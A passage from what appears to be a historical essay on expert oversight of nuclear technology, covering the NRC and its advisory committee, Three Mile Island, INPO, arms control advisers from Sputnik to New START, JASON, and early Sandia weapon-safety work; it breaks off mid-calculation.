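Publication also has drawbacks. Libby feared that good people would refuse to serve if their individual views became public. In 1956 most of the committee's members were willing to release the letters Anderson wanted, but they did not want this to become routine. A committee that knows its letter will be quoted may also soften it to get every member to sign. Even so, the 1957 act seems a clear improvement. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had written their advice in secret, so the public could not ask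 why the President had rejected it.

### The emergency-cooling hearings and the split of 1974

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering much larger reactors. If a big pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, one of these cores might melt through its containment, so safety depended on emergency systems that would flood the core in time. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The commission issued interim standards for the emergency systems and opened public hearings on the standards in January 1972.

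The hearings lasted until July 1973 and filled more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist, both of the Union of Concerned Scientists, led the questioning for a coalition of environmental groups. Some of their best evidence came from engineers at the government's own laboratories in Idaho and at Oak Ridge, who testified that they doubted the computer models behind the standards. These engineers had the access and technical skill to find the problem, but the division that paid for their safety research was also in charge of developing new reactors, and the official who controlled their budget had a reactor programme to deliver. At the end of 1973, after eighteen months of damage to its reputation, the commission made a fairly modest change to the standards. Among other things, it lowered the highest permitted temperature of the metal around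 the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new energy research agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over weapons and reactor development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975. Distrust of the Atomic Energy Commission was one reason for the split. Another was that the White House wanted a single agency for energy research after the Arab oil embargo, and it was hard to make such an agency responsible for regulating reactors as well.

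Five commissioners run the NRC. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The act allows a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The ACRS kept its statutory duties when it moved to the NRC, as Nourbakhsh (2023) notes in *The enduring legacy of ACRS*.

### What the regulator can do

Unlike the atomic scientists of 1945, the NRC's safety experts can stop a reactor from being built or run. A company needs a licence from the NRC to build or run a commercial reactor, and the NRC attaches conditions to each licence, such as how much equipment must be working for the reactor to stay on. The NRC can also order a running reactor to shut down. In March 1979 it shut down five at once because a contractor's computer program had miscalculated the stress an earthquake would put on their pipes.

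Resident inspectors give the NRC continuing access to nuclear plants. They work full time at a plant and can walk into the control room unannounced. After some years they move to another site so that they don't grow too close to the operators.

The NRC also has a formal procedure for employees who think it has made a mistake. An employee files a differing professional opinion, and managers appoint a panel, usually of three, that includes someone from a list the employee supplies. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides, and the employee can appeal. Managers must answer the employee in writing, but the employee can't block a decision. Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The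 NRC rejected his opinion and then his appeal, and the plant kept running.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped.

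The experts had concentrated on a different accident, in which a large pipe breaks suddenly and automatic systems respond. The hearings of 1972 and 1973 were mostly about that. Some people had noticed the danger from small leaks. In 1977 a valve had stuck open in much the same way at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned in writing that operators might shut off the emergency water too early, but nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

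President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the main problems were with people and organisations, not equipment. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year. It then required better control rooms, training on simulators and emergency plans for the surrounding area, and put more resident inspectors in the plants. The Kemeny commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more power.

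The reactor engineers kept their posts and gained new powers, which fits Haas's theory that leaders turn to the experts who were already warning about an accident after it happens. But the accident also changed the definition of the problem, from pipes and pumps to operators and managers, and that brought in different people, including psychologists who studied control rooms and veterans of the nuclear navy. Haas's theory doesn't fit this second change, but Stampnitzky's account predicts it.

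### The industry's own inspectors

Many of the navy men went to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in Atlanta at the end of 1979. Its first head, Dennis Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the submarine *Nautilus*. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere would ruin them all. Some writers now propose a similar body for AI companies.

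Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and engineers borrowed from other utilities. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks, then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but once a year it shows them to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting, with each company's name beside its grade. Rees found that executives dreaded being near the bottom in front of their peers. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

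INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years, but the embarrassment produced little change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and within about a year the company's two top executives had left. Rees concluded that INPO's persuasion worked largely because the NRC had the power to close a plant.

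Critics object most to INPO's secrecy. The consumer group Public Citizen sued to obtain INPO reports held by the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely when their comments will stay private. That may well be true, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's grades. It is also hard to show how much INPO itself achieved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and utilities had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running.

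### Too close or too cautious

The best evidence that the NRC has sometimes been too accommodating to the industry comes from Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve stuck in 1977. In 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks in the lid of the plant's reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of December. The owner wanted to wait for a scheduled shutdown in the spring. NRC managers chose not to issue the order and agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither the resident inspectors nor INPO's teams had found the damage. The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare the owner expense had weighed heavily in the decision to wait.

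The evidence for excessive caution is mostly about time and money. NuScale, which designed a small reactor, said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work to get the design through the NRC, whose technical review took about three and a half years. Licensees pay for most of the NRC's work through fees, so a slow review both delays them and raises their bills. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* (2026), Senator Shelley Moore Capito said that the NRC had just renewed a reactor's licence in little more than half the time and cost that had been normal two years before. If the review was as thorough as before, which her statement does not establish, much of the earlier effort was wasted.

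NuScale's case can also be used against the critics. In 2020 the ACRS pointed out that in some accidents, water with too little boron (which absorbs neutrons) could collect inside the reactor, flow back into the core and restart the chain reaction. The company changed the design. Both charges can be true, because an agency can demand too much paperwork from a newcomer and still be reluctant to close a plant that is already earning money.

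### The order of May 2025

Congress passed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act in 2024, telling the NRC to work faster. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It gives the NRC 18 months to decide whether a new reactor of any type may be built and run, and a year to decide whether an old one may keep running. The NRC must also cut staff and rewrite its rules together with the President's budget office and the cost-cutting team known as DOGE. The order reduces the people and functions of the ACRS to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations", and directs the committee to focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" licensing issues.

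Because of the 1957 act, Trump could not abolish the committee by order. But the act sets a maximum of 15 members and no minimum, and much of the committee's work came from the NRC's own rules. On 17 November 2026, the NRC published a rule cutting back that work (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). The rule requires the committee, which has had nine members over the past year, to have at least seven. The committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals or check the NRC's safety research every three years. It will also lose the right to propose a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. Its reviews will not cover emergency planning outside the plant or physical security, although the NRC can still ask it for a particular study. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

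The NRC expects the rule to save less than $400,000 a year, so saving money can't be the main purpose. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the rule puts the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The best argument for the change is that Congress made the ACRS review everything when the government had hardly any reactor safety staff, and the NRC has since built up a large one, as Rep. Harshbarger's office argues in *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*.

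The NRC's loss of experts weakens that argument. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Crowell also said the NRC was meeting its new deadlines partly because applications were arriving one at a time, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

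The committee can still criticise the NRC's proposals. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite much of its reactor licensing system in a single 553-page rule, which Nieh said would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The ACRS's letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), supported the rule "at a high level" but warned that the breadth and speed of the work could produce contradictions, and that dropping detailed requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities. Two of its comments recall the Fermi dispute. The first was that the draft guidance did not make clear whether designers must analyse a sudden surge in the chain reaction that the reactor fails to shut down. In some very small reactors, such a surge could be worse than a loss of cooling.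 The second was that the guidance assumed any design meeting the older rules has enough layers of protection, though the NRC wrote those rules for large water-cooled reactors. The letter is public, so anyone can check whether the final rule deals with these points.

The commission's independence has weakened more than the committee's. A presidential order of February 2025 required independent agencies to submit important new rules to the White House for review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, who said that the President had given no cause. The commission was back to five members by early 2026. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that at the commission's annual conference Nieh called the NRC an independent regulator, said that independence does not mean isolation, and defined success as "shovels in the ground". Libby could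 have defined it the same way in 1955. The split of 1974 remains in law, and the NRC insists that it still reviews every application independently, but it now judges itself partly by how much gets built.

The NRC is also scaling back the public hearings that Congress required in 1957. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) relaxed the procedure for hearings that the law requires even when nobody objects to a licence. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that, when somebody does object, a rule of November 2026 sets strict deadlines and no longer requires staff to compile a file of documents for the hearing.

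Congress may go further. The House has passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, which was awaiting action in the Senate in November 2026. The American Nuclear Society, in *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills*, called it perhaps the most contested of the six bills the subcommittee approved in July. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9613 (119th) Bill Overview* (2026), the bill as introduced would have the ACRS review an application only if the NRC asked it to. The regulator would then decide whether to consult the committee, as it did before the Fermi letter.

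## Arms control and non-proliferation experts become officials, 1957 to 2026

Reactor experts could hold up a licence, but experts on nuclear weapons policy had no similar power, because a president needs no permit to build a missile or reject a treaty. The weapons experts instead gained access to secrets, a place in high-level meetings and an agency of their own, all between 1957 and 1961.

### Four ways in after Sputnik

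The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. The rocket that launched it could probably also carry a warhead to the United States. Within weeks, President Eisenhower made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), his full-time science adviser. He also moved an existing advisory committee into the White House and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its 18 original members, whom Adler (1992) lists in *The emergence of cooperation*, included Isidor Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Haas would expect a shock like Sputnik to make leaders turn to experts, and Eisenhower did, though he already knew these experts. Killian had led a secret study of surprise attack for him in 1954 and 1955.

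Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974) says the committee was supposed to check the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" that agencies sent to the White House. The committee advised the Budget Bureau as well as the President, so a weapon its panels thought unworkable could lose its funding. Guyford Stever, who later held the adviser's job, argues in his memoir, *In War and Peace* (2002), that the adviser and the committee were at first virtually the only people in the White House working on national security. He credits them with better missiles and spy satellites, and with stopping some truly bad ideas.

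Several members came to arms control through weapons work. Jerome Wiesner had directed the staff of a 1957 study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. He later wrote, in a passage Adler quotes, that its conclusions convinced him no feasible defence could protect Americans as long as the Soviet Union kept matching the American effort.

In the summer of 1958 the committee's scientists got a chance to shape a treaty. American, British, Soviet and other experts met in Geneva to decide whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, a committee member, led the Western side. After seven weeks the experts agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which would monitor sound waves, earth tremors and radio signals and collect radioactive debris. They thought it had a good chance of detecting explosions of five kilotons, about a third of the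 power of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower proposed treaty talks the next day.

The agreement soon broke down. Underground tests that autumn produced weaker tremors than the experts had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes would look like possible bombs. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion as much as 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were inventing reasons to retreat from the agreement. Scientists could estimate how many suspicious tremors a network would leave unexplained each year, but governments had to make the political decision of how many to accept. Another Geneva conference, on preventing surprise attack, met late in 1958. According to the political scientist Johan Holst, whom Adler cites, Western experts there often said that logical argument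 ought to persuade the Soviet side, but the conference ended without any agreement.

In August 1958 Eisenhower also set up the Committee of Principals to coordinate arms control policy. The science adviser sat on it with the secretaries of state and defence, the head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Although the adviser had no department, he could now argue with the people who ran the weapons programmes before they settled the government's position.

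JASON, which began work in 1960, gave younger academics a way to advise the government. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for it through a non-profit institute. Members, at first nearly all physicists, kept their university jobs and spent several weeks each summer on problems that agencies brought them, many of them secret. They chose their own new members, which gave them some protection against a sponsor who wanted friendlier advice. In 2002 the agency pressed JASON to admit three people of its choosing. JASON refused and lost the agency's money, but another Pentagon office took over the funding.

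The fourth body, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had the firmest legal basis because Congress created it by law in September 1961, at President Kennedy's request. White House scientists had first recommended it, according to Stever. Its director was the chief arms control adviser to both the President and the secretary of state, and worked under the secretary's direction. Congress was wary of the agency. It required background investigations of the staff and forbade any reduction of American forces except by treaty or further legislation.

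| Body | Who paid | Who had clearances | Whom it reported to | What it could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957 | The White House | Its part-time members and their panels | The President | Nothing by law, but its criticism could cost a programme its budget |
| Geneva conference of experts, 1958 | The governments taking part | Western delegates, under their own governments' rules | Those governments | Nothing |
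| JASON, 1960 | The Pentagon, and later other agencies too | Most members | Whichever agency ordered the study | Nothing |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1961 | Congress, through an annual budget | Its permanent staff | The President and the secretary of state | Nothing alone, but its director could appeal to the President |

### How an idea about missile defence became a treaty

The best evidence that these people changed policy comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave almost all of their territory undefended against each other's missiles. This was an unusual goal for two enemies, and Adler argues that the idea came from a community of American experts. He traces it through four stages.

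The experts first worked out the argument outside government, at RAND, at Harvard and MIT, and in meetings of scientists. It depends on what survives a surprise attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and could destroy 800 of the other's by striking first. A defence that can stop 200 missiles is little use against all 1,000, but it can stop the 200 that remain after a surprise attack. Its owner may therefore be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The other side can see this, so it builds more missiles or plans to fire them early. On this view, both countries are safer if their weapons are well protected and their cities are not. The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the theory behind the argument. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control, and an expanded version printed the next year sold out its 20,000 copies. The factions Adler describes agreed on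 little beyond their opposition to rivals, such as people who expected to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. If he is right, that shared opposition was enough to give them influence.

Politicians then took up the idea. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser and brought many RAND analysts into the Pentagon. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that Schelling's view had "permeated civilian leadership", according to the Harvard Kennedy School's history of its own nuclear work. Most senior military officers thought the theory peculiar. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, this was because it seemed to imply that American forces perhaps should not aim at Soviet missiles, and that American cities should perhaps go undefended even if a defence became possible.

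Institutions then kept the idea in circulation. In 1969 Schelling told a House subcommittee that how safe retaliatory forces were from attack had become the main test for choosing weapons and designing arms agreements. He attributed this to a decade of talking, holding hearings and preparing budget justifications.

Finally, the argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race had to reach Moscow. Two Americans presented a paper on it in 1964 at a session of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met privately. The Soviet Union still paraded a missile interceptor that November. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who travelled to the Soviet Union 42 times, began regular meetings with Soviet scientists in 1965. When McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin still replied that defence was moral and attack was not. His government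 signed the treaty limiting missile defences in 1972.

The last stage of Adler's account is the least secure, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Adler himself lists several, including the American lead in technology, the wish for recognised parity and the hope of saving money. The technological lead alone might explain the treaty's subject, since a country that is behind in missile defence has good reason to want both sides to give it up. His account explains the American decision better, because the United States was giving up a race it had some prospect of winning.

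### The Cuban crisis and fallout

The simplest rival explanation is fear. Perhaps any two governments that frightened would have looked for rules. In October 1962 the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and within a year they had installed a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. RAND analysts had found in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners showed no apparent interest in arms control, but a later study that Adler cites found some change after the crisis.

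Public protest is another explanation. Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had turned up in milk, and people in many countries demanded an end to testing. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, draws on his earlier case studies of American protest movements, one of which he had joined. He found that Eisenhower had preferred other proposals, and that protest at home and abroad forced his administration to give priority to a test ban. Protesters had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began, but they could help again when the Senate voted on a treaty.

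The 1963 treaty stopped the tests that produced most of the fallout but permitted underground tests, where scientists disagreed about whether inspectors could detect cheating. The United States had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union had offered three. So protest and the Cuban crisis probably explain much of the timing of these agreements, and the experts' work explains more of their content. Many of the experts had hoped for more. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled in a 2012 talk kept by the Federation of American Scientists that Eisenhower called the failure to ban all tests the greatest failure of his administration.

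### Why Nixon dismissed his scientists

The argument about missile defence became public in the late 1960s and damaged the science committee. The Johnson administration planned to build a defence called Sentinel at 17 sites. In March 1968 Garwin and Hans Bethe criticised such systems in *Scientific American*. Garwin's *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* describes the article as a public summary, based on physics, of their work on the committee's panels. They were able to explain, without revealing secrets, that cheap decoys could confuse an expensive interceptor.

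President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was meant mainly to protect missile silos, and made it known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgements. Former science advisers and committee members then testified against the plan in Congress. Stever recalls one senator saying that he could not find any former presidential science adviser who supported the system. Herman Kahn, a strategist who did support it, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public or consulted on defence opposed it. Safeguard still survived in the Senate in August 1969, on the vice-president's casting vote.

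The Pentagon also had experts, but it did not always report their views accurately. John Foster, its research director, claimed that a panel's report had found Safeguard's equipment would do the job. *Advice and Dissent* reports that Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, replied that Foster's remarks implied recommendations "that in fact we did not make". Outsiders had trouble judging who was right while the report was secret.

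Garwin also led a review for Nixon of a proposed supersonic airliner. He opposed the airliner and later testified against it in Congress, which ended its funding in 1971.

At a meeting in late 1972, Nixon's staff told the science committee that it was being disbanded. The members had planned to discuss how to improve their relations with the President. Stever arrived late and met the physicist Luis Alvarez coming out, who told him, "We've been fired." In January 1973 Nixon abolished the White House science office as well. Its national security duties went to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, so the Pentagon took over part of the work of checking itself. Congress could have objected within 60 days but did not.

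Stever thinks it is too simple to blame the committee's abolition on the scientists' dissent alone. The National Security Council's staff had grown much larger under Kennedy and taken over the defence questions on which the scientists had built their reputation. That left the science office with pollution, food and energy, where physicists had less of an advantage. The Vietnam War had soured relations further. Stever later held what remained of the adviser's job, which may have made him charitable, but the timing supports him, because Nixon abolished the committee more than three years after the missile defence hearings and had been ignoring its advice well before then. Whatever Nixon's reasons, no statute protected the committee.

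The next year the head of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to President Ford's counsel that most knowledgeable people considered the new arrangements insufficient (the letter is at the Ford Library). In 1976 Congress created a White House science office by law. Later presidents set up science councils, including the present one, by executive order, and can abolish them the same way.

The arms control agency's statute did not protect the people who worked there. Its director, Gerard Smith, had led the negotiations that produced the 1972 treaty. Senator Henry Jackson thought the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles gave Moscow too much and pressed the White House for changes. In 1973 the agency lost about a third of its budget and most of its senior officials.

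### Non-proliferation becomes a career

Preventing other countries from getting the bomb gave experts much steadier employment than negotiating treaties between the superpowers, which happened every few years. Prevention required people to inspect plants, examine export applications and read intelligence every day.

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the spread of nuclear weapons an urgent concern. President Johnson asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a committee on the problem. Its members were mostly former officials and businessmen, plus two veterans of the science committee, George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York. They considered whether the United States might accept, or even assist, the spread of nuclear weapons to friendly countries, but rejected this in their unanimous report of January 1965. The report recommended a worldwide non-proliferation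 treaty, a complete test ban and more pressure on allies as well as enemies. It also advised Johnson to put a treaty ahead of the plan for a shared nuclear fleet that would include West Germans, a plan Soviet leaders strongly opposed.

Johnson kept the report secret, and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, disliked it. Serious bargaining with Moscow began only in 1966, when the fleet plan was failing for other reasons. Much of what the committee recommended became American policy, but it is hard to show that the committee caused this.

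Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each government declares its nuclear material. Inspectors check each plant's accounts by counting, weighing and sampling the material, and they leave seals and cameras behind. They aim to detect the loss of about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, in time for other governments to react. Inspectors can't close a plant or make arrests, and a government may refuse to admit a particular inspector. The agency's board can report a country to the United Nations Security Council.

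For years the inspectors mostly saw what governments chose to declare. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre while a secret weapons programme went on in other buildings at the site. A stricter agreement now gives inspectors more information and wider access. It had been accepted by 140 countries when Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, wrote about the system in the magazine Asterisk.

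India's 1974 nuclear test created more work for non-proliferation experts than the treaty had. India had used a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries drew up lists of equipment that required inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency hired more staff. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred most nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons unless they accepted inspection of all their nuclear plants. The arms control agency had to assess the risks of new cooperation agreements, and the NRC had to license the exports.

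India soon tested the NRC's power to stop exports. It wanted American fuel for its reactors at Tarapur but refused full inspection, and in May 1980 the NRC voted unanimously against the shipment. President Carter, who had signed the 1978 act, overruled the NRC to protect relations with India. The act allowed this unless Congress objected. The House did object, but the Senate backed him by two votes. The act left the final decision to elected politicians, but it forced a president to overrule the experts in public.

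By then people could spend a career on the subject. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, ran non-proliferation policy at Carter's State Department and often consulted Doty. He told the Harvard Kennedy School that "the clearest way of carrying an idea into a government is inside a skull". Daniel Poneman started as a student research assistant on the subject at Harvard in 1975 and coordinated proliferation policy in the White House from 1990. He later became deputy secretary of energy under President Obama, then ran a nuclear fuel company before returning to Harvard.

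Nye pointed out that there are only nine nuclear powers today, whereas Kennedy had expected 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The difference can't measure how much experts prevented, because Kennedy's figure was a guess about what might happen. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that there are so few because nearly all governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. American and Soviet protection, and the threat of sanctions or force, were major reasons for those decisions. Inspectors and export officials made a bomb harder to build and secret programs more likely to be caught, which probably mattered most for governments that were still undecided.

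### From a Harvard report to Nunn-Lugar

The clearest case of a university study turning into a government programme began in the summer of 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, gathered a group to study what would happen to some 30,000 nuclear weapons if the state guarding them collapsed. Their report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, used little jargon and came out quickly. Steven Miller, a co-author, told the Harvard Kennedy School that he and Carter stuffed the envelopes themselves to send it to Congress.

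Senator Sam Nunn and Congressman Les Aspin had already proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on a package that combined humanitarian aid with dismantling weapons, but they withdrew it in mid-November because few colleagues wanted to vote for foreign aid in a recession. Carter briefed Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar on 19 November, and a larger group of senators heard the argument over breakfast two days later. A new bill, which Carter helped to draft, concentrated on securing and destroying weapons, and allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million that Congress had already given it. The Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 8 before the end of the month.

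The report helped recast an unpopular aid package as a way for Americans to protect themselves. The school's history calls it decisive, but that is a university praising its own work, and it leaves out Nunn's earlier attempt, which shows that a powerful senator wanted something similar before Carter briefed him. The episode fits both Haas's account of uncertain leaders and Stampnitzky's account of an alliance of a problem, the people who understand it and something a state can do about it.

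Carter joined the Pentagon in 1993 to oversee the programme and became secretary of defense in 2015. According to American figures that the school cites, Nunn-Lugar eliminated more than 7,000 warheads and placed 22,000 scientists in civilian work, though Russia would probably have retired some of those warheads anyway. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, found that friendships formed between American and Soviet scientists before 1991 helped joint projects start quickly. The network later lost influence as Russian scientists ran out of resources and bureaucratic interests deepened its divisions. Russia let the main agreement with the United States lapse in 2013.

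### The agency, the panel and the cuts

The end of the Cold War removed much of the demand for arms controllers. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, told the Harvard Kennedy School that people considered the problem solved and "the nuclear experts sort of got shoved to the side". Senator Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted fewer foreign policy agencies. In April 1997 President Clinton needed Helms to let the Senate vote on a treaty banning chemical weapons, and that month Clinton agreed to merge the arms control agency into the State Department. Congress passed the necessary law in 1998, and the agency closed on 1 April 1999.

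Supporters of the merger reasonably argued that arms control would carry more weight inside a large department than in a small agency the department could ignore. Most of the staff kept their jobs, but the government lost a director whose only task was to argue for arms control. John Bolton, the under secretary who took over the work in 2001, was a leading critic of arms control treaties, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Adler's idea had lasted thirty years in law, and it ended when officials who did not believe in it held the relevant posts. The new administration also dismissed the State Department's entire board of outside scientific advisers on arms control, according to the board's chairman, Garwin, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*.

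The Pentagon's contract with the MITRE Corporation, the non-profit that managed JASON, let any federal agency order a JASON study by adding a task to the contract. Three days before the contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for its successor and offered to pay for a single study instead (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). The office responsible refused to explain why. JASON nearly disappeared because other agencies had no easy way to hire it without the contract, even though nobody had abolished it or taken away a clearance.

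JASON survived more because it had other sponsors than because of its reputation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads, had studies under way and awarded a $5 million contract for three, including a secret one on how plutonium ages. Defense Daily reported that the NNSA later extended the contract for up to a year. Members of Congress defended JASON as a source of independent advice. In December 2019 Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group, which it expected a different office to manage, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

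JASON still depends on a contract that expires. In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage JASON's roughly 70 members after 27 August, when MITRE's latest contract was due to end. It planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres, because the research had to be unbiased, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

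The experts in permanent posts have had a harder time. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration as part of government-wide cuts, then hurried to rehire most of them. In July the State Department laid off more than 1,300 people and combined its arms control and non-proliferation bureaus. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had given American inspectors the right to visit Russian missile bases, although they had not been able to do so since 2020.

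## Engineers who made nuclear weapons safer from inside the laboratories, 1968 to 1990

Arms controllers argued about what governments should do with nuclear weapons, and a president could always answer that this was a political question. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, New Mexico, made the narrower claim that some American bombs might explode by accident in a fire or a plane crash. Sandia designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, including the switches that arm them, so its engineers had clearances, permanent jobs and laboratories in which to test the claim. In 1974 they asked the government to repair or withdraw the older weapons, but the Air Force kept one type on alert until 1990.

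### Three crashes

In the 1960s the Strategic Air Command kept some of the Air Force's nuclear bombers in the air at all hours with hydrogen bombs on board. In January 1961 a wing of one of these B-52s failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out as the plane broke up. Three of the eight crew died. One bomb landed under its parachute with little damage. The other smashed into waterlogged farmland, and searchers dug 50 feet down without recovering a piece that contained uranium. According to the physicist Sidney Drell, only a single switch that stayed in its off position prevented a full nuclear explosion.

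*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better to such a crash. The kits were in the supply system, waiting for the Air Force to install them. William Stevens, who ran safety work at Sandia and wrote the history after he retired, knew of no procedure for checking that such modifications were installed on time.

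In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling plane above Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft. One of the bomber's four nuclear bombs landed intact, and searchers recovered another from the sea in April. The conventional explosive in the other two went off on impact and scattered plutonium. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The conventional explosive in all four of its bombs went off, and the clean-up took four months. The Strategic Air Command then ended its airborne alert, although loaded bombers still stayed ready for takeoff beside runways.

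In the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb, ordinary explosive surrounds the plutonium and must detonate at several points at once to cause a nuclear explosion. At Palomares and Thule the explosive went off unevenly, so it scattered the plutonium instead. A crash that sent electric current to the detonators would be far worse, because it might cause a full nuclear explosion.

### The standards of 1968

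A typical requirement for a new warhead in the 1960s allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a premature nuclear explosion. It did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the problem, according to Stevens. Suppose the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them. Then the national risk was

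1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 1/100,

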